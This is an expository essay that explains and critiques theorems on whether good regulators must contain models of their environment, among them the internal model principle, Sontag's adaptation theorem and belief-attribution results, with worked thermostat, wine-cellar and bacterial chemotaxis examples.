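Harwood and colleagues consider an environment with *n* states and *m* actions, whose transition probabilities are fixed but unknown. The agent sees the current state and always takes the same action in the same state, so it has *m*ⁿ possible policies. Its reward depends only on the state and isn't the same in every state. An outsider knows the reward function but initially knows nothing about the transition probabilities, so Harwood and colleagues treat all possible environments as equally likely.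 Learning the optimal policy then gives the outsider exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment.

The proof combines two facts. First, every policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. For any two policies, we can swap the effects of their actions in each state where they choose differently. The second policy then does in the altered environment exactly what the first did in the original, so every environment that favours one has a counterpart that favours the other. Second, environments in which two policies tie for best make up a zero share of the total, just as a single point makes up none of a line's length. The policies therefore divide the possible environments into *m*ⁿ equal parts, and learning which part contains the true environment gives log₂ *m*ⁿ = *n* log₂ *m* bits.

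With 3 states and 2 actions, there are 8 policies, and the optimal one carries 3 bits. With 10 states and 4 actions, it carries 20 bits, but the environment has 360 independent transition probabilities. Twenty bits about 360 unknown numbers are a very partial model, not enough to simulate the environment.

The figure is the same whether the agent discounts future rewards, adds them up over a fixed period or averages them over an unlimited one. The one exception is that a one-step period requires a starting distribution that gives every state a nonzero probability. The figure is also a maximum, because being told one of *m*ⁿ possibilities gives at most log₂ *m*ⁿ bits of information.

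The figure is the same for every policy, even one that takes the same action in every state, because learning that one action is best everywhere rules out just as many environments. So such a policy is a nontrivial model here, provided that it is optimal and the outsider knows it. A machine jammed on the same action would behave identically but carry no information. The bits come from the link between environment and policy, which some process of learning or design must have created, and they can't be found by examining the policy alone.

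The theorem assumes complete ignorance at the start. Harwood and colleagues extend it to any starting beliefs that stay the same when the actions are relabelled, but few people have such beliefs. Somebody who watches a driver brake before a bend already knows roughly what a brake does, so may learn less than the formula suggests. The theorem also requires full observation and an exactly optimal policy with no memory or randomness. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a nearly optimal policy carries.

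### Replacing entropy with the shortest program

Shannon entropy and information are defined using probabilities, which a single record of events doesn't provide. Giulio Ruffini's *The Algorithmic Regulator* avoids this problem by using Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity *K*(*x*) of a record *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed general-purpose computer print *x* and stop. A very short program can print a million zeros, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself. Choosing a different computer changes *K* by at most a constant that doesn't depend on *x*.

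In Ruffini's set-up, the world *W* and the regulator *R* are both deterministic programs. They exchange signals for a fixed number of steps while the world prints a readout. He compares this readout with the one the world prints when the regulator is off and sends only zeros. The gap between them is

Δ = *K*(readout with regulator off) − *K*(readout with regulator on),

and a regulator is good if Δ is positive. The information that world and regulator share is

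*M*(*W*:*R*) = *K*(*W*) + *K*(*R*) − *K*(*W*, *R*),

which is the number of bits saved by describing the two together instead of separately. (This *M* is a quantity, unlike Wentworth's memory.) Ruffini counts the regulator as containing a model of the world if it is positive, beyond a small margin that the theory can't resolve. This is a new sense of "model", and nothing inside the regulator has to stand for anything outside it.

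His main theorem concerns someone who sees the readout with the regulator on and wonders which world and regulator produced it. This person hasn't seen the readout with the regulator off, but knows its complexity. Before seeing anything, this person gives each program a probability that halves with every extra bit of length. Afterwards, the probability of any particular pair is at most

*C* × 2^(*M*(*W*:*R*) − Δ),

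where *C* depends only on the computer. The derivation is short:

1. Given the readout *x* with the regulator on, the probability of a pair is about 2^(*K*(*x*) − *K*(*W*, *R*)), so shorter joint descriptions are more likely.
2. By the definition of shared information, *K*(*W*, *R*) equals *K*(*W*) + *K*(*R*) − *M*(*W*:*R*).
3. *K*(*W*) can't be much smaller than the complexity of the readout with the regulator off, because anyone who has the world's program can run it without the regulator and get that readout.
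4. Substituting these into the exponent, and dropping *K*(*R*), which could only lower the probability, leaves *M*(*W*:*R*) − Δ plus a constant.

If the gap is 30 bits and a regulator and world share only 10 bits of information, the probability of that pair is at most about a millionth of *C*. Ruffini concludes that a large gap makes it exponentially unlikely that the regulator and the world share little information.

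This doesn't follow, because the theorem limits the probability of each pair separately and there may be a huge number of pairs. For example, a radio might print a long string of static unless the regulator holds down the mute button, in which case it prints zeros. The regulator's whole program is "hold down the button". The gap is about as large as the static is long, yet the regulator shares almost no information with the radio. If the static is *L* bits long, each such radio gets a probability of roughly 2^(−*L*), as the theorem requires. But the observer knows only how complex the static is, and roughly 2^*L* strings are that complex. There are therefore roughly 2^*L* such radios, and their combined probability needn't shrink as *L* grows.

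Ruffini's appendix contains a similar case, in which the world prints zeros if the regulator's first few signals are right and a patternless string otherwise. He accepts that simplifying the readout in a single run doesn't prove that regulator and world share information, and offers the probabilistic theorem as the remedy. That theorem applies to only one pair at a time. The stronger conclusion would require further facts about the world and regulator, such as how complex each is alone and how complex they are together.

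Simplicity also has the same weakness as low entropy. If a greenhouse would be too hot every day without a grower, its record is already very simple, so a grower who keeps it fine every day hardly changes the record's complexity and may not qualify as a good regulator. Ruffini advises choosing a readout that isn't already simple with the regulator off. This helps an experimenter, but the theorem then applies to fewer cases.

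He applies his definition to an on/off thermostat and judges that it contains a model, because its rule reflects facts about the room, such as that heating warms it. He doesn't calculate how much information the thermostat shares with its environment, but it can't be much, since a regulator can't share more information than its own program contains, and a thermostat's program is tiny. He also describes regulators as behaving as if they had an objective and a planner, but concedes that every deterministic regulator has a policy and that having one doesn't show it solves any optimisation problem.

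Unlike Wentworth's theorem, Ruffini's doesn't require the regulator to be optimal, and unlike Harwood's it needs no probabilities for the world's states. However, it depends on *K*(*x*), which no algorithm can compute for every *x*. Ruffini suggests using compression software such as gzip, which gives an upper limit on *K*. But the difference between two upper limits may be larger or smaller than the true gap. If a world with its regulator off printed the digits of π, gzip would save little space beyond what it gains from there being only ten digits, although a short program can generate them all. The experimenter would then measure a large gap where the true one was close to zero.

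## The internal model principle of control theory

The internal model principle is about ordinary feedback control, in which a regulator keeps measuring an error and correcting it, a case that the good regulator theorem and its repairs barely address. According to the principle, a controller that brings the error to exactly zero and holds it there, despite a disturbance that never stops, contains a copy of whatever generates the disturbance, so "model" here has the reproduced-dynamics sense.

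### A cellar next to a boiler

Suppose a wine cellar is *x* degrees warmer than its owner would like, and that its temperature changes according to

*x*′ = −*x* + *bu* + *d*,

where *x*′ is the rate of change of *x* in degrees per hour. The rock around the cellar is at the right temperature and pulls the cellar back towards it, which accounts for the −*x*. A boiler next door heats the cellar at a rate *d*. The owner has an air conditioner with setting *u*, which is negative for cooling, and *b* is the unit's strength. Let *d* = 1 and *b* = 1. With the air conditioner off, the cellar settles at one degree too warm.

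The simplest feedback makes the setting proportional to the error. With a gain of 9, *u* = −9*x*, so *x*′ = −10*x* + 1 and the cellar settles at *x* = 0.1. It can't settle at 0, because the air conditioner would then be off and the boiler would warm the cellar again. A gain of 99 would cut the error to 0.01, but the air conditioner would also react strongly to every small fault in the thermometer. Wonham (2018) notes in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* that error feedback alone needs high gain to reduce the final error.

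Integral feedback instead sets *u* = −*z*, where *z* is a running total of the error, so *z*′ = *x*. While the cellar is too warm, the total rises and the cooling increases. The temperature can settle only when *z* stops changing, which means that *x* = 0. At that point *z* = 1, and the cooling cancels the boiler's heat. The standard PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller includes this integrator.

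The integrator is a model of the boiler in that, once the error is zero, both obey the same equation. The boiler's heat is constant, so *d*′ = 0, and the integrator obeys *z*′ = 0. Any constant satisfies this equation, and the errors the controller has received determine which constant the integrator holds.

The cellar has to get too warm before the integrator starts to act, but the error then shrinks to zero while the boiler is still on. Conant and Ashby thought that no regulator reacting only to errors could eliminate them completely.

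The owner could also measure the boiler's heat and cancel it by setting *u* = −*d*. This works without an integrator as long as *b* = 1. But if dust clogs the air conditioner and *b* falls to 0.9, the unit removes only 0.9 degrees per hour and the cellar ends up 0.1 degrees too warm. Integral feedback still brings the error to zero, because *z* keeps rising until it reaches 1.11.

| Controller | Final error if *b* = 1 | Final error if *b* = 0.9 |
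|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1 | 1 |
| **Proportional, gain 9** | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| **Direct cancellation** | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Integral** | 0 | 0 |

### Disturbances that oscillate

Suppose the boiler is replaced by a ventilation shaft that alternately warms and cools the cellar, so that *d* = sin *t*, with a cycle of 2π (about 6.3) hours. Without control, the cellar's temperature swings 0.71 degrees either side of the target. The integrator increases this swing to 1 degree because its running total lags behind the error, so the cooling comes at the wrong time.

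A controller that removes this disturbance needs two internal variables:

*z*₁′ = *z*₂ and *z*₂′ = −*z*₁ + *x*, with *u* = −*z*₂.

When *x* = 0, these are the equations of a weight bouncing on a spring once every 2π hours. The controller therefore contains an oscillator with the same frequency as the disturbance. Early errors set the size and timing of the oscillation, and then the error dies away completely. This works for any positive *b*. To handle the boiler too, the controller would also need an integrator.

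The oscillator's frequency has to match the ventilation cycle's, though. If the cycle runs 10% faster than the oscillator, the cellar's temperature swings by 0.23 degrees forever. Bin, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, point out that the regulators of the 1970s cope with an uncertain plant but not with an uncertain exosystem. Since the mid-1990s, control theorists have developed adaptive methods for uncertain exosystems.

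### Francis and Wonham's theorem

Francis and Wonham (1976), in *The internal model principle of control theory*, proved their theorem for linear systems, whose equations, like the cellar's, only add variables and multiply them by constants. If a controller regulates exactly and continues to do so after small changes in the plant's parameters, it must use feedback from the error, and its feedback path must contain "a suitably reduplicated model" of the exosystem's dynamics. The model is "reduplicated" because a controller that regulates several independent outputs needs a copy for each.

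The main idea of the proof fits the cellar:

1. Put identical controllers in two cellars with the same disturbance *d*, one with *b* = 1 and the other with *b* = 0.9. Let the controllers measure both *x* and *d*, but don't tell them *b*.
2. If both regulate exactly, the error is eventually zero in both cellars. The first controller's output must then be −*d* and the second's −*d*/0.9.
3. Controllers that measured only *d* would receive the same input and settle on the same output, which would be wrong in at least one cellar. So they need feedback from the error.
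4. Once the error is zero, the two controllers again receive the same input. Because they are linear, the difference between their states then changes exactly as the state of one controller would if it received no input at all.
5. The difference between their outputs is 0.11*d*. The controller can therefore produce a signal proportional to the disturbance without any input, which means that it contains a generator of the disturbance.

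The argument fails without the change in *b*, because when *b* is known, direct cancellation regulates perfectly without such a generator. Wonham's first claim is that a controller that uses error feedback and regulates perfectly has an internal model. The second is that any controller that regulates perfectly and robustly must have both error feedback and an internal model. The second claim is stronger because it replaces an assumption about how the controller is built with a requirement of robustness.

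The restriction to small changes is important. If the air conditioner were wired backwards, so that *b* was −1, integral feedback would keep heating a warm cellar. The designer therefore has to know the sign of *b*, though its exact size doesn't matter.

### What the controller copies

The internal model is a model of the exosystem, not of the plant or the wider world. The integrator in the cellar doesn't record how fast the cellar loses heat, how strong the air conditioner is, or even the boiler's heat by itself. A total of 1.11 could mean that *d* = 1 and *b* = 0.9, or that *d* = 1.11 and *b* = 1. The same integrator could hold a car's speed against a steady headwind.

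Wonham illustrates the principle with Mark Twain's account of learning to be a river pilot, in which an older pilot tells him to "steer by the shape that's in your head". The theorem requires much less than a pilot's knowledge of the river, which covers sandbars, bends and what happens to a boat that gets too close to them. Wonham says that the river's "shape" corresponds in his mathematics to any typical trajectory of the exosystem.

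The controller must reproduce the control signal that holds the error at zero. In a nonlinear system, this signal depends on the plant as well as the exosystem, so "a copy of the exosystem" isn't quite the right description of the internal model. Suppose the cellar's temperature depended on the square of the disturbance, so that *x*′ = −*x* + *bu* + *d*², with *d* = sin *t* as before. Since sin² *t* = ½ − ½ cos 2*t*, the controller has to produce a constant plus an oscillation at twice the disturbance's frequency. An oscillator with the original frequency, feeding the air conditioner directly, would produce neither. Bin and colleagues credit Huang and Lin with realising that a good internal model has to generate the required control signal.

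Early nonlinear results mostly covered constant disturbances. In 1990 Isidori and Byrnes stated the general problem for disturbances that vary over time and studied solutions close to an equilibrium. Others later extended the theory to wider ranges of starting conditions. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator*, however, there is generally no complete nonlinear counterpart with the same guarantees without further assumptions about the system's structure.

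### A version with only states and rules

Wonham (1976), in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*, took a different route to generality and proved a version for abstract automata, which are machines that step from one state to the next by a fixed rule. His 2018 version needs only sets of states and functions between them. It makes four assumptions about the exosystem, plant and controller taken together:

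- **Internal stability:** wherever the whole system starts, it ends up in a set of states that correspond one-to-one with the exosystem's states.
- **Perfect regulation:** every state in this set is a good one.
- **Error feedback:** as long as the system is in a good state, the controller's next state depends only on its current state.
- **Detectability:** while regulation is perfect, someone who saw only the sequence of controller states could work out the exosystem's state.

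By the first assumption, each exosystem state *s* corresponds to exactly one controller state, *h*(*s*). By the third, the controller then follows its own rule, *f*′. If *f* is the exosystem's rule, then *h*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*′(*h*(*s*)), so *h* is a homomorphism. It is also one-to-one. If two different exosystem states corresponded to the same controller state, the controller would go through the same sequence of states forever in both cases, and observing it could not distinguish them, which would contradict detectability. The controller therefore contains an isomorphic copy of the exosystem.

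This proof is so short that one reader of the blog post *the internal model principle a straightforward explanation* suspected the theorem of assuming its conclusion. The post's author replied, "That sounds about right", but added that Wonham claims real controllers satisfy the assumptions when they do their job. If the theorem does assume its conclusion, the interesting question is how many real controllers satisfy its assumptions.

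*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* shows how to read the copy as a set of beliefs. It also describes two of the principle's assumptions as strong. One is that the controller stops responding to the plant whenever the state is good. A controller dealing with noise has to keep reacting to stay within its margin of error, so it never runs independently of the plant. The room thermostat has no model in this sense, but it isn't a counterexample to the principle because it doesn't meet this assumption either. It switches on and off all day to keep the room within a range.

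The other strong assumption is that states of the exosystem correspond one-to-one with states of the whole system. Baltieri, Biehl and their co-authors find this hard to motivate in practice. Without it, they can still prove that the controller has a model, but it is a model of the exosystem, the plant and the controller itself taken together.

### Sontag's theorem for systems that adapt

Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* (2003) proves a version of the principle that doesn't require the system to be divided into plant and controller, or its regulation to be robust. Sontag dropped these requirements because a living cell has no such built-in division, and biologists can't easily check whether it would still regulate perfectly after arbitrary changes to its chemistry.

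Sontag's theorem is about a system with one input and one output. The system adapts to a class of inputs if, for every input in the class and every starting state, its internal variables stay bounded and its output returns to zero. He concludes that one can rewrite the equations of such a system to split it into two parts, one of which receives only the output. When the output is zero, this part can generate every input in the class.

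Sontag replaces robustness with signal detection, the requirement that a sudden change in the input affect the output. Some such requirement is needed because a system whose output is always zero adapts perfectly to every input without containing a model of anything. Formally, the output or one of its time derivatives must depend directly on the current input, whatever state the system is in. Sontag points out that engineers usually want the opposite. Passengers in a car with ideal cruise control wouldn't notice a hill, whereas an organism often needs to notice a change before returning to normal.

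Signal detection and robustness exclude direct cancellation for different reasons. If the owner of the cellar sets *u* = −*d* and *b* is exactly 1, the equation becomes *x*′ = −*x*, and the temperature does not respond to the boiler at all, so signal detection fails. If *b* is 0.9, the temperature does respond to the boiler, but it no longer returns to the target, so the cancellation is not robust.

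For linear systems, Sontag's proof is a piece of algebra. Write *s* for the operation of taking a rate of change, so that 1/*s* means taking a running total. The cellar with integral feedback then satisfies *sx* = −*x* − *x*/*s* + *d*, which rearranges to

*x* = [*s* / (*s*² + *s* + 1)] *d*.

The *s* in the numerator turns any constant into zero, which is why the cellar adapts to the boiler. In general, a disturbance that doesn't die away has no lasting effect on the output only if the numerator of this fraction cancels it.

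The cellar and the integrator can both be recovered from the fraction for the overall response to the boiler alone. Dividing *s*² + *s* + 1 by *s* gives *s* + 1 with a remainder of 1. By Sontag's formula, the system is therefore equivalent to one with 1/(*s* + 1), the cellar, in the forward path and 1/*s*, the integrator, in the feedback path. For the ventilation cycle, the numerator would need the factor *s*² + 1, and the feedback path would contain an oscillator.

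The proof for nonlinear systems uses a run in which the output is always zero. In the cellar, if *x* stays at zero then so does *x*′, and the equation *x*′ = −*x* − *z* + *d* reduces to *z* = *d*, so the internal state *z* equals the disturbance *d*. Signal detection guarantees that the input appears in such an equation and that one can solve for it.

The theorem also requires the exosystem to keep returning close to where it started, as constants and oscillations do. Nonlinear systems must meet two further technical conditions, which Sontag says are quite strong, especially the second.

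### Bacteria that adapt to their surroundings

Sontag had bacteria in mind. *Escherichia coli* moves towards nutrients by chemotaxis, changing how it swims as the concentration of chemicals around it changes. When the concentration of an attractant rises and stays constant, the activity of the cell's signalling system changes, then returns to its earlier level. Biologists call this perfect adaptation if the activity returns to exactly the same level whatever the new concentration is. *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology* (2020) explains that adaptation lets the cell detect changes over a wide range of concentrations because the receptors become less sensitive before their response saturates.

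Yi, Huang and colleagues argued in 2000 that integral feedback is responsible. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* describes their explanation. The concentration of some molecule must grow in proportion to the running total of the error, which can happen if the output controls how fast the cell makes the molecule and the cell breaks it down at a fixed rate. In *E. coli*, the integrator is the adding and removing of methyl groups on the receptors. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* describes the mechanism as robust because its central properties depend on this process and not on the rest of the signalling pathway.

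Sontag works through a model of the receptors by Iglesias and Levchenko. It has *x*₁ unbound receptors and *x*₂ bound ones, and the input *u* is the concentration of attractant outside the cell:

*x*₁′ = *a*₁ − *a*₂*x*₁ + *a*₃*x*₂ − *a*₄*x*₁*u*

*x*₂′ = *a*₅ − *a*₆*x*₂ + *a*₄*x*₁*u*

The total activity is *a*₂*x*₁ + (*a*₆ − *a*₃)*x*₂. Adding the two equations removes *u*, since binding only moves receptors from one group to the other. What remains is that the total number of receptors, *B* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, changes at the rate

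*B*′ = (*a*₁ + *a*₅) − activity.

So *B* is a running total of the gap between the activity and a fixed level. The system can come to rest only when this gap is zero, however much attractant there is. With illustrative values of *a*₂ = *a*₆ = 2 and the other constants set to 1, the resting states are as follows.

| Attractant *u* | Unbound *x*₁ | Bound *x*₂ | Total *B* | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
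| 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |

The total *B* reflects the attractant outside, while the activity is the same in every row. Sontag admits that his theorem isn't necessary for this model, because the integrator is visible in the equations. He expects it to be more useful for choosing between models. If a cell adapts perfectly to constant signals, any model of it that meets the theorem's conditions and has no integrator is wrong. He suggests that similar reasoning may apply to circadian clocks as internal models of day and night.

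The integrator may not be a part that anyone could point to, however. *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination*, a study of another bacterium, mentions systems that adapt by an incoherent feed-forward loop, in which a signal increases an output and also increases something that suppresses it. A simple example is

*z*′ = *u* − *z* and *x*′ = *u*/*z* − *x*.

For any constant positive signal *u*, the suppressor *z* settles at *u* and the output *x* settles at 1. Neither equation is an integrator, and the output has no effect on the suppressor. But if *w* = *x* − ln *z*, then *w*′ = 1 − *x*. So *w* is a running total of the error, as Sontag's theorem requires, although it is not the concentration of any molecule in the system.

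It is also uncertain how many cells adapt perfectly. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* (2023) suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a living cell. The theorems don't cover near-perfect adaptation. In the cellar, proportional feedback with a gain of 99 and no integrator leaves an error of only 0.01. So does a leaky integrator, whose total slowly decays (*z*′ = *x* − 0.01*z*). A biologist who measured an error of 1% couldn't tell from that alone which of the two produced it.

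*E. coli* is also simpler than most bacteria, which have several versions of its chemotaxis proteins and more complex pathways, as Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues (2011) note in *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network*. An integrator alone also doesn't determine how well a bacterium finds food. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) observe in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* that integral feedback guarantees that activity returns to its resting state under constant input, but does not determine how fast the cell should adapt.

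### Thobani's spring and rock

Thobani (*Synthese*, 2024) argues that the principle's definition of "model" is far too permissive to support claims about minds. Under the definition, which he takes from Wonham's 2018 version, a controller has a model if its next state depends only on its current state and a one-to-one function maps exosystem states to controller states. He looks for systems that meet this definition but plainly have no model.

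The first is a bicycle with a suspension spring. The exosystem is the terrain under the front wheel, and the controller is the spring, whose length depends one-to-one on the terrain's height. Thobani chooses terrain in which each change of height is half the one before, until the ground becomes level. The height then follows a rule, so the spring's length does too, and regulation counts as perfect once the bicycle is level. The spring meets the definition, but only because the ground pushes on it. It carries information about the terrain only while the terrain acts on it, so nobody could use it to simulate the terrain ahead.

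The physics of this example is doubtful. On level ground, a spring carries the same weight at the top of a hill as at the bottom, so its height can't be inferred from its length. The example would work if something held the frame at a fixed height. But by the time regulation is perfect, the ground has levelled out, and the spring copies only the rule that the height stays the same.

Thobani considers repairing the definition by requiring that the exosystem have no causal effect on the controller during perfect regulation, which would exclude the spring. He objects that people who cite the principle in cognitive science don't check whether their systems meet this requirement, and that the repaired definition would still be too weak.

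To show the second point, he describes a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach for good; if it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed, where it stays. The rock also contains a clock, perhaps in its pattern of radiation, so its state at any moment consists of a time and a place. The states "on the beach at an even time" and "on the seabed at an odd time" form one group, and all other states form another. The rock is in the first group exactly when the wave is high, so it moves between the groups in step with the waves, although they no longer touch it.

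The rock therefore has a model of the waves under this definition. Thobani thinks this is absurd because the rock doesn't use the model for anything. He adds that a person couldn't use it either without an infinitely long list of which clock states belong to which group. That is less convincing in this example, since anyone who could read the time off the rock would only need to know whether that time was odd or even. But the prediction would then depend mostly on the person's rule rather than on the rock.

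He thinks the problem is that mappings are too easy to find. In his view, a genuine model has variables that some agent uses to predict variables in the world, and this use helps explain the agent's success. He leaves open whether the agent must also be able to run the model offline, without relying on the environment.

### Is an integrator a model?

The best reply to Thobani is that the rock regulates nothing. It meets the definition of a model, but the theorem doesn't apply to it, because the theorem's conclusion is about controllers that succeed. In a successful controller, the copy also produces the control signal that holds the error at zero, and Bin and colleagues define the internal model partly by this output. For example, if someone changed the integrator's total from 1 to 2, the air conditioner would overcool the cellar until the total came back down.

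On this reply, the integrator does better than the thermostat as a model in the used-representation sense. The thermostat's bent strip is only a reading of the current temperature. When the cellar is at its target, the integrator's input is zero whether the boiler is giving out one unit of heat or two, and only its total differs. The total therefore represents something the thermometer doesn't show at that moment, although it is still just a sum of past readings. The oscillator goes further. If someone unplugged the thermometer, it would keep countering the ventilation cycle for a while, which amounts to acting on a prediction.

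But many cognitive scientists want an internal model that would let an animal consider an action without performing it, and an integrator doesn't make that possible. It stores an estimate of how much correction the cellar needs, but no information about what would happen under a different setting. So Thobani is right that the principle doesn't support the claim that brains must simulate possible futures, even if his rock is not a counterexample to the theorem.

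The principle doesn't support the claim that an optimal policy requires a model either, because optimal control is different from exact regulation. Suppose the owner of the cellar gives equal weight to the squares of the temperature error and the air conditioner's setting. With *b* = 1, the best compromise for any constant *d* is to leave the cellar *d*/2 degrees too warm. The rule *u* = −*x*, which uses no memory, settles at that temperature.

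Wonham writes that his theorem represents only a "primitive" kind of intelligence and leaves open adaptation, learning and real problem-solving. For brains, the principle may be more useful as a hypothesis to test than as a proof. Mireille Broucke, a control theorist at the University of Toronto, uses it this way in a monograph on the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. She asks whether the cerebellum's structure and inputs would let it cancel disturbances with adaptive internal models, and whether experiments are consistent with its doing so.

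## Models as beliefs an observer can attribute to a regulator

At the Artificial Life conference in October 2025, Virgo and colleagues presented a theorem stating that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them correctly as sensor readings come in. The theorem applies to animals, robots and even doorstops. It also applies to room thermostats, which the internal model principle doesn't cover. It needs very few assumptions because here a regulator has a "model" if an observer can attribute such beliefs to it, which is a weak requirement.

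### Two coupled machines

The agent and its environment each have a set of possible states, *X* and *Y*. If the agent is in state *x* and the environment is in state *y*, one step of time goes as follows:

1. The agent takes an action *r*(*x*), which depends only on its state.
2. The environment moves to a new state *y*′ and sends the agent a sensor reading *s*. Both depend on *y* and the action.
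3. The agent moves to a new state *u*(*x*, *s*), which depends on its old state and the reading.

Nothing is random, but the reading needn't reveal *y*′.

An observer then decides which pairs (*x*, *y*) count as success. These pairs form the good set, *G*. Because *G* contains pairs, success can concern the environment, as with a room's temperature, or the agent itself, as with an animal's body temperature. The agent is a good regulator if there is a regulating set, *R*, that meets three conditions:

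- *R* contains at least one pair.
- Every pair in *R* is also in *G*.
- *R* is closed, which means that from any pair in *R*, the next step leads to another pair in *R*.

A system that starts in *R* therefore stays in *G* forever.

### A thermostat in a small room

Suppose a room can be at 18, 20 or 22 °C. On each step it warms by two degrees if the heater is on and cools by two degrees if it is off, but it never leaves this range. The sensor reports only whether the room is now at 22 °C. The thermostat has two states, "on" and "off". It goes to "off" after a reading of 22 °C and to "on" otherwise. The owner objects to the room being at 18 °C with the heater off or at 22 °C with the heater on.

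| Now | Room next | Reading | Heater next | Good now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **On, 18 °C** | 20 °C | below 22 | on | yes |
| **On, 20 °C** | 22 °C | 22 | off | yes |
| **On, 22 °C** | 22 °C | 22 | off | no |
| **Off, 22 °C** | 20 °C | below 22 | on | yes |
| **Off, 20 °C** | 18 °C | below 22 | on | yes |
| **Off, 18 °C** | 18 °C | below 22 | on | no |

Let *R* contain (on, 18), (on, 20) and (off, 22). The first pair leads to the second, the second to the third, and the third back to the second. All three pairs are good, so the thermostat is a good regulator.

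### From the regulating set to beliefs

For each agent state *x*, the observer now attributes to the agent the belief that the environment is in one of the states that appear with *x* in *R*:

ψ(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) is in *R*}.

So when the thermostat is on, the observer attributes to it the belief that the room is at 18 or 20 °C, and when it is off, the belief that the room is at 22 °C.

We can check that these beliefs update correctly by comparing them with the reasoning of a person who starts from the same belief. Suppose the heater is on and the person knows only that the room is at 18 or 20 °C. One step of heating will take it to 20 or 22 °C. If the sensor then reads 22 °C, the person concludes that the room is at 22 °C. The thermostat has gone to "off", and the belief attached to "off" is also that the room is at 22 °C.

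If the sensor reports less than 22 °C, the person can work out that the room was at 18 °C and is now at 20 °C. The thermostat stays on, and the belief attributed to it is vaguer, that the room is at 18 or 20 °C. Virgo and colleagues allow this loss of information, since a person might also forget details that no longer matter.

The general proof is just as short:

1. Take any environment state *y* in ψ(*x*). By the definition of ψ, the pair (*x*, *y*) is in *R*.
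2. The agent acts, the environment moves to *y*′ and sends the reading *s*, and the agent moves to *u*(*x*, *s*).
3. Because *R* is closed, the new pair is also in *R*, so *y*′ is in the belief attached to the agent's new state.
4. This is true of every *y* in ψ(*x*) that would have produced the reading *s*. The new belief therefore includes every environment state that is still possible.

The argument also works backwards, so if the beliefs update consistently, *R* is closed.

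The observer attributes goals in the same way. While the agent is in state *x*, its goal is for the environment to be in one of the states that appear with *x* in *G*. For the thermostat, the goal is a room at 18 or 20 °C while the heater is on, and at 20 or 22 °C while it is off. The agent acts consistently with its beliefs and goals if its updated beliefs always imply that its goal is met, and if at least one of its states corresponds to a belief that isn't self-contradictory.

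The theorem states that this is equivalent to good regulation. The equivalence holds because each condition on *R* matches a condition on the beliefs. *R* is closed exactly when the beliefs update consistently. *R* contains a pair exactly when some belief leaves at least one possibility open. *R* lies inside *G* exactly when every belief implies that the goal is met.

Virgo and colleagues say that the attributed beliefs and goals are *R* and *G* "in disguise". The theorem is close to a translation from the language of states and steps into the language of beliefs and goals. But it covers every good regulator, whereas Conant and Ashby's proof covers only the simplest optimal ones, and the beliefs it attributes change in response to evidence. An observer can attribute beliefs about the surroundings even to an animal that regulates only its own body temperature, because the pairs in *R* include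 the state of the environment.

### Where the model comes from

The beliefs update correctly relative to a rule for how the environment changes, which Virgo and colleagues call the agent's model. In the example, the model is that the room warms or cools by two degrees per step. The observer supplies this rule, and nothing in the thermostat records it.

Suppose we move the thermostat to a draughty room where the temperature drops straight from 22 to 18 °C when the heater is off. The pair (off, 22) now leads to (on, 18), which is also in *R*, so *R* is still closed and the beliefs attached to "on" and "off" are the same as before. An observer could therefore interpret the same thermostat as having a model of either room. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and their theorem applies to any environment in which the agent would regulate successfully, including one the observer has only imagined.

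This is the reverse of a model in the extractable sense, because the observer must already know the environment's dynamics to find *R*.

### The doorstop and the detective

An observer can attribute to the doorstop a single, unchanging belief that the door is in some state in *R*. This belief is always consistent, because a door in *R* stays in *R*, however complicated its movements in a draught. Virgo and colleagues doubt that such a trivial interpretation is worth taking seriously.

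Their contrasting example is a detective who searches for clues, questions witnesses and rules out suspects until one remains. Each discovery changes the detective's state and narrows the belief attributed to the detective. They describe the detective as highly "intertwined" with the environment, because success depends on feedback between the two.

Many creatures from artificial life, such as Braitenberg's vehicles and Beer's simulated agents, fall between the doorstop and the detective, so the models an observer can attribute to them under the theorem may be nearly trivial. This deals with the apparent counterexamples, but it also means that no creature that regulates successfully, however simple, could count as evidence against the theorem.

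The theorem doesn't guarantee that a detective has an interesting model. A detective who accuses the butler in every case, and whose belief that the butler is guilty never changes, still qualifies as a good regulator. This is because regulation requires success from only one starting condition, and the butler is sometimes guilty.

To exclude him, we would have to require that the same detective, starting in the same state, name the right person by some deadline, whoever is guilty. The state in which he accuses the butler would then have to carry a different belief from the state in which he accuses the cook. Regulation without this stronger requirement doesn't force the beliefs to vary.

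### Beliefs with probabilities

The idea of attributing beliefs to a machine's states came from earlier work on probabilistic beliefs. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) assigned each state of a machine a probability distribution over a hidden variable. When the machine receives an input, the distribution assigned to its new state must be the one that Bayes' rule gives.

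One of their machines stores only the difference between its counts of two kinds of observation, such as heads and tails. An observer can interpret the machine as working out which of two biased coins is producing them. Suppose the first coin lands heads two-thirds of the time, the second lands heads one-third of the time, and the odds start even. Each head then doubles the odds on the first coin and each tail halves them, so three more heads than tails corresponds to odds of 8 to 1.

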